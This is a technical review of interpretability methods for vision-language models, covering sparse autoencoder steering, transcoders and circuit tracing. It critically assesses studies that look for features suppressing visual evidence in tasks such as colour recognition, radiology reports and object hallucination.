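If an SAE feature suppresses what the image shows, removing it should make the model rely more on the image. Researchers have edited SAE features in vision-language models to correct colours, improve X-ray reports and prevent hallucinated objects, with modest success. They mostly judged the edits by accuracy or error counts, which makes it hard to tell whether an edit removed a suppressor, weakened a competitor or strengthened the visual signal.

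### How to search for a suppressing feature

The search for these features begins with pairs of runs, one in which the model follows the image and one in which it ignores it. Ideally both runs use the same picture, since comparing a blue cup with a blue banana would mostly find features for cups and bananas. *Mirage Probes* found that rewording a question sometimes changes a model's response, so a researcher could look for two wordings of "What colour is this banana?" that make the model answer "blue" and "yellow" for the same photograph of a blue banana.

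The researcher then ranks the features by how much more active they are when the model ignores the image:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{ignored}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{followed}}$$

A feature can have a high Δ without affecting the answer. The gradient, which measures how fast the score of "blue" changes with the feature's activation, gives an estimate of its effect:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx z_i \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{score}(\text{blue})}{\partial z_i}$$

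Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation lowers the score for "blue" by 0.5. Removing the feature should then raise the score by about 2. This first-order estimate assumes the slope stays at −0.5 as the activation falls to zero. Later layers may compensate for the removal, so the real gain could be 1 or even 0. But one gradient computation gives an estimate for every feature in the dictionary, so the researcher only has to test the most promising ones by removing them.

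The removal itself needs some care because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. If W is the decoder matrix and b its constant, the SAE misses the part e = h − (Wz + b). Decoding the edited features z′ and adding e back gives

$$h' = (Wz' + b) + e = h + W(z' - z)$$

With this formula, the activation changes only if a feature changes. Setting the example feature to zero subtracts 4 times its direction from h.

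The researcher then measures U on the blue and grey bananas, as in the working definition. If the example feature is active only on the blue banana, removing it should raise U by about 2.

The random features used for comparison should be active about as often as the candidate and change h by a similar amount. If 32 of an SAE's 32,768 features are active at each position, a randomly chosen feature has about a 0.1% chance of being active there, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. The candidate should also be tested on new pictures, because the best of thousands of candidates can look good by chance. Zhou, for example, ranked features on one set of construction pictures and evaluated them on another.

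Even a successful edit is weak evidence that the SAE has found a direction the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with SAEs whose decoders stayed frozen at random directions. The ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 on a test of causal editing, and those with frozen decoders scored 0.56.

### Steering with features from recoloured objects

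*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, the study of blue bananas in ten models, ended by trying to correct the wrong answers in three of them. The researchers used 200 of the 493 recoloured objects to find features and the other 293 to evaluate the edits. They scored each feature by the difference between its average activation on recoloured and on ordinary pictures, multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. They called the 50 highest-scoring features that were more active on recoloured pictures "visual features", and the 50 highest-scoring ones that were more active on ordinary pictures "prior features".

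While the model ran, they averaged the activations over all token positions, turned the visual features up and the prior features down, and added the resulting change W(z′ − z) at every position. They compared this with linear steering, which needs no SAE and adds the average difference between activations on recoloured and ordinary pictures. These are the results for each model's best layer:

| Model | Accuracy before | SAE steering | Linear steering |
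|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 86.0% | +2.0 points (layer 4) | +1.4 points (layer 12) |
| InternVL2 8B | 83.6% | +3.8 points (layer 3) | +3.4 points (layer 3) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.4% | +2.0 points (layer 3) | +3.4 points (layer 6) |

The largest gain, 3.8 points, is a net 11 pictures, since SAE steering corrected 14 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. The researchers tried five layers per model and up to 25 combinations of strengths. They mention no separate pictures for choosing among these settings, so the figures in the table are probably too optimistic.

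Other settings did worse. In InternVL2, neither method gained more than 0.3 points at the layer where, according to the paper, the picture's colour overtakes the remembered colour. Steering only the last token had no effect. In pilot experiments, replacing the activations with the edited reconstruction, rather than adding only the change, reduced accuracy by 2–5%. In Qwen2-VL, linear steering beat SAE steering at every layer tested.

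The paper concludes that steering has to happen before the conflict between image and memory develops. A simpler explanation is that the edit adds more of whatever distinguishes recoloured pictures from ordinary ones, early enough for later layers to use it. That would strengthen the visual signal and help whether or not anything suppresses that signal.

The feature selection also makes this method bad at finding suppressors. A "prior feature" is more active on a yellow banana than on a blue one, so it may simply encode visible yellow. The method would miss a memory feature that responds equally to any banana. A suppressor that responds to a banana's blue colour by lowering "blue" would be more active on the recoloured picture, so the method would label it a visual feature and turn it up.

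The SAEs are also questionable because each had more than 14,000 features but was trained on the averaged activations from a few hundred runs at most. Many features may therefore describe individual training pictures. The paper reports no comparison with random features, and linear steering did about as well, so the gains are weak evidence that the individual features matter.

### What the suppressed features in radiology models encode

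Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) chose features more directly in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, a study of chest X-ray reports with the same lead author. Their main model was RadVLM, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained for radiology. At each of four layers, they took the 500 or so features whose activity differed most between error-ridden and accurate reports. They then removed these features one at a time while the model wrote reports on 100 validation X-rays, and counted the errors in the results.

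If removing a feature lowered the number of errors, they put it on a "suppress" list. If removing it raised the number, they put it on a "boost" list. The combined edit sets the first group to zero and doubles the second, but the researchers scaled down the total change:

$$h' = h + \alpha W(z' - z)$$

They used α = 0.2 for RadVLM, so a feature on the suppress list still kept 80% of its contribution.

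GREEN, a language model, scored each report by comparing it with a radiologist's and dividing the number of matching findings by the matches plus the errors. The average score rose from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne.

However, RadVLM's total number of errors rose. On 3,314 test X-rays, the edit removed 654 missed findings and added 1,112 false ones. GREEN can still rise because a recovered finding counts twice, as one more match and one fewer error. For example, a report with two matches and two missed findings scores 2/4, or 50%. If the edit recovers one missed finding and adds a false one, the report scores 3/5, or 60%, with the same number of errors. The result was better on a second set of X-rays, with 850 fewer missed findings and 223 more false ones.

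Nooralahzadeh and colleagues looked up the passages in RadVLM's own reports where each feature was most active. The suppressed features were mostly active on stock phrases. One responded to lists of negatives such as "No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia.", and 98% of its activity fell in the second half of the report. Others responded to confident descriptions of catheters, to pairs of findings that often occur together, and to the standard wording for a normal scan. The researchers think the model tends to produce these phrases regardless of what the X-ray shows.

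A habit of that kind competes with the image's influence on the output. Weakening a phrase like "No pneumonia" means the model can report a finding instead, but that doesn't show that the feature was blocking visual information. The finding may not even have come from the X-ray, since the model also invented many more findings. Testing for suppression would require matched X-rays with and without pneumonia.

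The effects of individual features are also open to doubt. Removing the feature for lists of negatives led to nine fewer location errors in 100 reports, but the best of 500 features could easily do that by chance. Another feature was strongly active in only 152 of 9,951 reports, or one or two in every 100, yet removing it apparently led to 23 more missed findings in the 100 screening reports. It may have been weakly active in others, but 23 still looks too large.

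The results are also suspiciously uniform. At layer 24, removal raised the number of false findings for 494 of the 500 features, and at layer 16, it lowered the number of severity errors for 450 of the 500. It seems unlikely that nearly all the candidates have the same role. Something shared by all the edited runs, such as reconstruction error if the screening step introduced any, would produce the same pattern. Removing random features in the same way would have revealed such a shift, but the paper doesn't report that control.

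### When two useful sets of features don't add up

Suppression might involve several features, so a researcher may need to edit them together. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* tested whether edits that are useful separately can be combined. It used Qwen3-VL-8B and simple puzzles about coloured shapes on a 4 × 4 grid, such as whether there are more yellow squares than blue circles. It defined a "pattern" set of features that were more active on one type of puzzle, and a "global" set that separated complex reasoning from plain captioning.

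The edit multiplied the contributions of the chosen features at the image positions:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j} (\lambda - 1)\, z_{j,t}\, v_j$$

A scale λ of 2 doubles a feature's contribution and a scale of 0 removes it. The study used a scale of 2 for the pattern set and 0.5 for the two sets together, which made the edits equally large. Control sets with shuffled features received the same treatment:

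| Features edited | Scale | Change in accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern set | 2 | +1.0 points | 11.0% |
| Pattern and global sets | 0.5 | −1.7 points | 14.7% |
| Shuffled pattern set | 2 | −0.8 points | 15.4% |
| Shuffled pattern and global sets | 0.5 | −0.7 points | 14.7% |

The paper concludes that the two sets of features interfere when both are strengthened. But under its formula, a scale of 0.5 halves the features, which should lower accuracy if they are useful, whether or not the sets interfere. A scale of 1.5 would have strengthened the features by the same amount and properly tested the effect of strengthening both sets together.

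The experiment may not have followed the formula. Under the formula, a scale of 1 changes nothing, but in a separate experiment at layer 10, a scale of 1 lowered accuracy by 16 points. The edit may have replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, or the scale may have meant something different in practice.

The paper attributes the interference to geometry. The two sets' contributions have an average cosine similarity of −0.33, so they point in somewhat opposite directions and partly cancel. This cancellation is mild, much weaker than the near-total loss of signal that the paper's theory describes. If both contributions have length 1, their sum has length √(2 − 0.66) ≈ 1.16, compared with 1.41 if they were perpendicular.

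The joint edit lowered accuracy by one point more than its shuffled control and lowered accuracy on four existing benchmarks, by 6.3 points on one of them, so the choice of features probably matters. But the shuffled sets changed just as many answers as the real ones, so the number of changed answers can't be used to identify special features. Removing the pattern set entirely changed 57% of answers, and removing both sets changed 77%, but the study reports no comparable figure for removing random features that were equally active.

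### Directions for real and hallucinated objects

In *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, Hua, He and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-NeXT-8B caption photographs and collected its layer-25 activations at 1,784 words for objects. Half of these words named objects in the picture, and half named objects the model had hallucinated. They then used an existing SAE for that layer to identify two features, one active more often on the hallucinated words and the other active more often on the real ones.

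They added the direction of the "faithful" feature at the visual tokens and subtracted the direction of the "hallucination" feature at the words the model had already written. This lowered the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6% | 25.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% | 41.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4% | 38.5% |

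The captions stayed about the same length in the two LLaVA models and became longer in InstructBLIP, so shorter captions don't explain the drop in hallucination. Reversing the directions increased hallucination in all three models, which is evidence that not every large disturbance reduces it. On POPE, however, the F1 score rose by only about half a point in the LLaVA models and fell slightly in InstructBLIP.

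The edits also differ from switching a feature off. Hua, He and colleagues subtracted the hallucination direction whether or not the feature was active. The vector they added or subtracted was 60% as long as the activation in LLaVA-NeXT and 80% as long in LLaVA-1.5. An edit that large can introduce a signal that the unedited model never produces.

It is also strange that the directions worked in other models, since separately trained models have no particular reason to use the same direction for the same thing. The researchers took the directions from an SAE for layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B and used them at layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5 and layer 8 of InstructBLIP. They compared against random features when predicting hallucinations but don't report steering with random directions of the same length, which might have worked too.

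*Dr. No* (2026) describes a related method, SAVE, which uses SAE features linked to visual processing to reduce object hallucination. *Dr. No* itself steers features associated with answering or abstaining, to control whether a model answers. This kind of edit doesn't necessarily affect how the model processes the image, and neither does subtracting a refusal direction, as Gupta and Chakraborty did.

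### The black apple

No feature in these studies meets the working definition of a suppressor. The closest candidate is in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, where Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder. The model described a picture of a black apple as red, and a feature associated with red strawberries was strongly active. When they turned that feature down, the model answered "black".

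Lyu and colleagues say that the strawberry feature suppressed the apple features, but the example doesn't establish this. The feature may only have added evidence for "red", in which case removing it let the model answer "black" without strengthening the visual signal. Turning up the apple features could also correct the answer, but that would work under either explanation. In another example, the model reported a dog in a picture of sheep until they turned down a weakly active dog feature. That feature looks like a false visual signal, and turning it down corrects the answer without unblocking anything.

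Their larger experiments do compare against random features. On one part of POPE, LLaVA-1.5 got 84.6% of questions right. Zeroing the features most specific to each image lowered this to 63.1%, while zeroing random features lowered it only to 84.3%. But the random features came from outside the 20 most active ones, and the SAE keeps only about 20 active at a time, so many of the random features were probably already at zero. The experiment also shows the opposite of suppression, since the model did worse without the image-specific features.

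The correction method that Lyu and colleagues propose strengthens useful features. It compares the SAE's activations on the original picture and on a noisy copy, and adds the difference:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \lambda\,(z - z_{\text{noisy}})$$

The intervention strengthens features that noise weakens and weakens those that noise strengthens. It leaves ten features that were highly active on every image unchanged. With λ = 1, accuracy on the same part of POPE rose from 84.6% to 87.8%, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 55.1% to 51.2%. The gains also appeared in four other models, so this is better evidence of a practical benefit than the single apple example.

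The method decodes all of z̃ instead of adding only the change to the original activations, so the SAE's reconstruction may account for some of the gain. The reconstruction is probably not the main cause, because it would be almost the same with a λ of 0.1, which helped much less.

Testing whether the strawberry feature suppresses anything would require pictures of the same apple in black and in red. A convincing result would require many such objects and a comparison with random features that are equally active in the same pictures.

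## Tracing complete pathways from image patches to the answer

Lyu and colleagues' experiment with the black apple did not show whether the strawberry feature raised "red" or lowered "black". A map of the links between features could show which it did. Circuit tracing produces such maps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method for language models in *Circuit Tracing*, and two studies from 2026 apply it to a vision-language model, Google's Gemma 3 4B.

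### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't show how the features in one layer give rise to those in the next. The MLP layers are the main obstacle, because they transform their input in a nonlinear way. A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP layer. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$\text{SAE}(x) \approx x, \qquad \text{TC}(x) \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

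Each transcoder feature measures how strongly the MLP layer's input points in one direction and, if the value is large enough, adds another direction to the output. Once each MLP layer is replaced by its own transcoder, researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma's language model, using plain text, captioned photographs and questions about images. At each position, 48 features per layer are active. Each transcoder only approximates its layer's MLP output, so the map includes the difference, MLP(x) − TC(x), as an "error node" to make the two add up to the MLP's exact output. Error nodes have no interpretation and no incoming links, so the map would not show suppression that happened inside one.

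### Measuring a link between two features

For one particular input, the method fixes every attention weight and every rescaling factor at its value in the normal run. What remains between two transcoder features is linear, and the strength of the link from feature s to a later feature t is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here, a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of s, d<sub>s</sub> is the direction s writes, and e<sub>t</sub> is the direction t reads. The matrix J describes how the fixed network carries a change from where s writes to where t reads.

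In an invented example, a "blue" feature on a banana patch has an activation of 4. An attention head at the answer position gives that patch an attention weight of 0.25, and the head's value and output matrices turn each unit of "blue" into 2 units of input to a "say blue" feature. The link's weight w is then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and its strength is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

Ignoring constants, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links. If another feature has a link of −3 to "say blue", the total is −1 and "say blue" stays off. If that other feature is active only when the banana is blue, the negative link is what suppression would look like. A competing memory feature would instead have a positive link to "say yellow".

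The graph normally contains only active features. In this example "say blue" is off, so it would be missing from the graph, along with the link that turned it off. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. They found the switched-off features by comparing prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, and an unknown one, "Michael Batkin", and looking for features that were active in at least one. Comparing two differently worded questions about the blue banana could reveal "say blue" in the same way.

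The complete graph runs from the embeddings of visual tokens and words, through features and error nodes, to the most likely output words. It is far too large to read, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and links with the most influence on the output. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. People then look at what activates the remaining features, label them and group similar ones. For Gemma, computing a graph takes 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and collecting examples for the graph's roughly 1,000 features takes 20 hours.

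### Mars, sea otters and a sixth finger

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, the researchers gave Gemma a photograph of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Features for planets in general feed into more specific ones, and then into one that represents both the appearance of Mars and the word "Mars". This last feature has the most influence on the answer. Features for rockets and space shuttles also activate, although neither is in the photograph. A photograph of a sea otter activates features for sea lions, for animals with "sea" in their names, and for the Pacific coast where sea otters live. A picture of a simple sum activates features for numerals, groups of three objects and arithmetic operations.

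To test the Mars circuit, the researchers turned off its mid-layer visual features and turned on the corresponding features from a photograph of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. This is reasonable evidence that the mid-layer features encode the planet's identity. However, the researchers ran the experiment on the version of the model in which transcoders replace the MLP layers, and they judged the results by inspection rather than measuring a success rate.

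In the example closest to suppression, Gemma is shown a picture of a hand with six fingers and gives the number as five. The graph shows a direct path from the image through features for the look of a hand and the number five. "6" scores no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The paper's main text describes the features for six as suppressed, but the appendix reports that the researchers found no feature for six in the graph. They lean towards the explanation that the vision encoder failed to encode the sixth finger.

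The graph would look the same whether the encoder lost the sixth finger or another feature suppressed "six", because no feature for six would be active in either case. Li, Li and colleagues could reconstruct animals' extra legs from the visual tokens of three other models, so encoding loss isn't a safe assumption. One could compare graphs for the same hand with five and six fingers, then turn off any feature with a negative link to "six" and see whether the two pictures' scores move further apart.

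### Removing the patches that a graph picks out

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained both SAEs and transcoders on every layer of the same model. They used each method to find the image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption, removed the top 1, 5 or 10 patches, and measured the drop in the word's probability. In the examples they show, the patches found with transcoders fit the word better, and removing them lowers its probability more. They give no averages over the dataset, so it's unclear how general the advantage is.

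There is also a mathematical reason to expect only a small difference. For a given layer and patch, the score sums each feature's activation f<sub>i</sub> times the effect of its direction d<sub>i</sub> on the word, which they calculate from the gradient g:

$$\sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot g) = (\hat{y} - b)\cdot g$$

The right-hand side contains only the reconstructed MLP output ŷ and the decoder's constant b. Both methods reconstruct the same MLP output, each leaving about 5% of its variance unexplained. If the patch scores are plain sums, any difference between the methods comes from the reconstruction errors and the constants. Such a difference would be weak evidence that transcoders capture the model's computation better.

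Damianos and colleagues also paired questions that don't need an image, such as "What is the capital of France?", with unrelated photographs. Removing the ten highest-scoring patches hardly changed the answer. The researchers take this as evidence that transcoders pick out real links between vision and language, but if the model doesn't use the photograph, removing ten patches should change nothing, however they were chosen. The graphs are better evidence, because they contain few links between the photograph and the answer.

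### Predicting hallucinations from the shape of a graph

The same study asked whether graphs for hallucinated answers have a different shape. It used 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark. With GPT-5's help, the researchers labelled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. They summarised each answer's graph with five numbers:

- the average number of nodes along a path
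- the number of layers a path spans
- the distance between its first and last token positions
- how evenly activation is spread over the features
- the share that belongs to the strongest feature

A logistic regression on these numbers predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.68. This means that, given a random hallucinated answer and a random correct one, the classifier scores the hallucinated one higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error for a sample of this size is about 0.04, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.77, and the signal is probably real but weak.

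The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and correct answers, was 0.60. If it got 60% of each class right, it would flag 60 of the 100 hallucinated answers and 20 of the 50 correct ones. Three quarters of the flagged answers would be hallucinated, compared with two thirds of all answers, so the classifier would be of little use as a warning system.

It is also unclear what the signal reflects. The most influential measure was token distance, which averaged 64.5 for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones. Shorter questions or answers could produce that difference, and the study compares the classifier only with guessing and with always predicting "hallucinated". None of the five measures distinguishes links that come from the image from other links, or positive links from negative ones, so the result is not direct evidence about suppression.

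### What fixed attention leaves out

In the banana example, the link's strength was proportional to the attention weight of 0.25. If the head had given the blue patch a weight of only 0.05, the link would have shrunk from 2 to 0.4. The graph would show the weaker link but not why the head gave the patch less weight.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report cases where it made their graphs essentially useless. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show why the model had picked that option.

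*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* holds attention fixed in the same way, and Damianos and colleagues break down only the MLP layers, so neither study can explain why a head attends to other tokens instead of the image. But a component that draws attention away from visual tokens can be a suppressor under the working definition. In the graph, an image suppressed this way could look much like the irrelevant photograph in the question about France, with few links to the answer.

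Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offer a way to fill this gap. Before the softmax, the attention score between two positions is a product of their two vectors, so one can write each vector as a sum of SAE features and multiply out:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{constants and errors}$$

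Here a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are the activations of features at the attending and attended positions, v<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> are their directions, and W<sub>QK</sub> combines the head's query and key matrices. A pair of features increases attention between the two positions if its term is positive and reduces it if the term is negative. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph.

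In one test, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in text, whether a banana is yellow and, in a separate prompt, whether it is red. Some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. In the "yellow" prompt, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first group of heads to the second, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

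In a vision-language model, this method could reveal a suppressor that works through attention. If the image comes before the question, the question can't change the keys of the visual tokens. So when a head attends less to the blue patches under one question than under another, the cause must be its query or the text positions that compete for its attention. A large negative term between a "bananas in general" feature in the query and a "blue" feature in the key would be a strong candidate for the suppressor. But the method explains scores before the softmax, and the final weights also depend on the scores at all other positions. Kamath and colleagues say that they still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

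Others are working on the same problem in language models. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active for each token. The graphs described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* include nodes for attention as well as MLP layers, and are available for Qwen3-1.7B.

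Knowing where a head attends doesn't show what information it passes on. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave four vision-language models several photographs and asked about the one that contained, for example, a zebra. They ranked the heads by how reliably they attended to the right photograph, and again by how well a small trained network could identify that photograph from the head's output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. The heads that mattered most for the models' answers were mainly those on both lists.

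### Separate circuits for images and text

Researchers can also look for circuits made of whole attention heads and single MLP neurons. This gives less detail than a feature graph but doesn't require holding attention patterns fixed. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study why models do worse on an image than on a text with the same content. They tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B on five tasks that exist in both forms, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words.

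For the text and image versions of each task, the researchers estimated every component's effect on the answer and kept the most important components. They replaced the other components' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. The circuit is the smallest set of kept components that preserves more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. On average, it contains 7% of components for text and 15% for images.

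After correction for chance, the two circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was 38% at the last token, 12% at the question and close to zero at the positions of the image or the text it replaced. Different components can still perform the same function, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the two circuits. Swapping the parts for the question or the last token did little harm, but swapping those for the image or text did as much damage as using random components.

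The visual tokens also come to resemble the corresponding text only in later layers, after much of their information has moved to later positions. When the researchers copied visual tokens from later layers back into earlier ones, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text. They picked the best layers for each case, which could inflate the gain, but a similar procedure on text prompts helped less in about 79% of cases. A model may therefore underuse an image because its visual tokens become usable too late, even if no component suppresses them.

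The circuits might still contain suppressors. Nikankin and colleagues ranked components by the absolute size of their effect, so a head that lowers the right answer's score ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. Keeping the sign of each effect would be an easy way to find candidate suppressors.

In *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, Shu and Li trained a joint sparse autoencoder on visual and language activations from LLaVA to find what the two kinds of input share. They found closely matched pairs of features for concepts such as food and animals. In their interventions, early-layer circuits were necessary for linking images to meanings, while later ones were increasingly sufficient to steer the output.

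### Direct and text-mediated routes

Visual information can reach the last token directly from the visual tokens or indirectly through the words of the question. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested which route Qwen3-VL-4B uses for three tasks: naming an object, saying where one object is relative to another, and saying where an object is in the picture. They ran the model on one picture but replaced the states of the question's words, in every layer, with those from a run on a second picture with a different answer. If the model then gives the second picture's answer, the visual information must be reaching the last token through the question's words.

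They also blocked attention along each route. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task and pictures | Answers that followed the words | Last token can't attend to image | Question can't attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, synthetic | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming, natural | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position, synthetic | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position, natural | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
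| Position in picture, synthetic | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position in picture, natural | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model names objects by the direct route, but blocking that route doesn't hurt performance because the words' states also contain the answer and the model uses those instead. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise but kept the words' states computed from the real picture, the model still answered at least 82% of questions correctly on every task. An ablation can therefore show what a model can do without a component, rather than what the component normally does.

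When the prompt listed possible answers, the model relied much more on the words when naming objects. This may explain why Kadir and Sonntag, who listed options, found a less direct route than Kim and colleagues, who didn't.

If a head weakens the direct route but the words already supply the answer, removing the head may change nothing, so the test could miss a suppressor. A search should therefore cover both the direct route and the route through the words, and ideally block one while testing components on the other.

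Accuracy on object position in natural images rose by 3.6 points when the last token couldn't attend to the image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct route sometimes adds a noisy, competing signal. If so, one visual signal is interfering with another, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether this amounts to suppression.

### Heads that count

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced a direct route in Qwen2.5-VL-7B down to individual heads. They used 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots and copied activations from one picture's run into the other's. Patching the visual tokens this way changed the count reliably up to about layer 15. After that, the information moved to the marker that opens the model's reply, where patching worked best at layer 23. Patching the user's question had almost no effect.

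Of the 784 heads, 43 were classed as important. Some of these, mostly in layers 18–24, attend to the dots and write number words. Others, in later layers, also write number words but hardly attend to the image, so they probably collect a count that earlier heads extracted.

Che and colleagues counted a head as important only if its score was above 0.05. The circuit therefore excludes heads with negative scores, which work against the count that the patch introduces. A negative score could come from a head that favours some other number or from one that lowers the correct number because the image shows it, and only the second kind would suppress the image.
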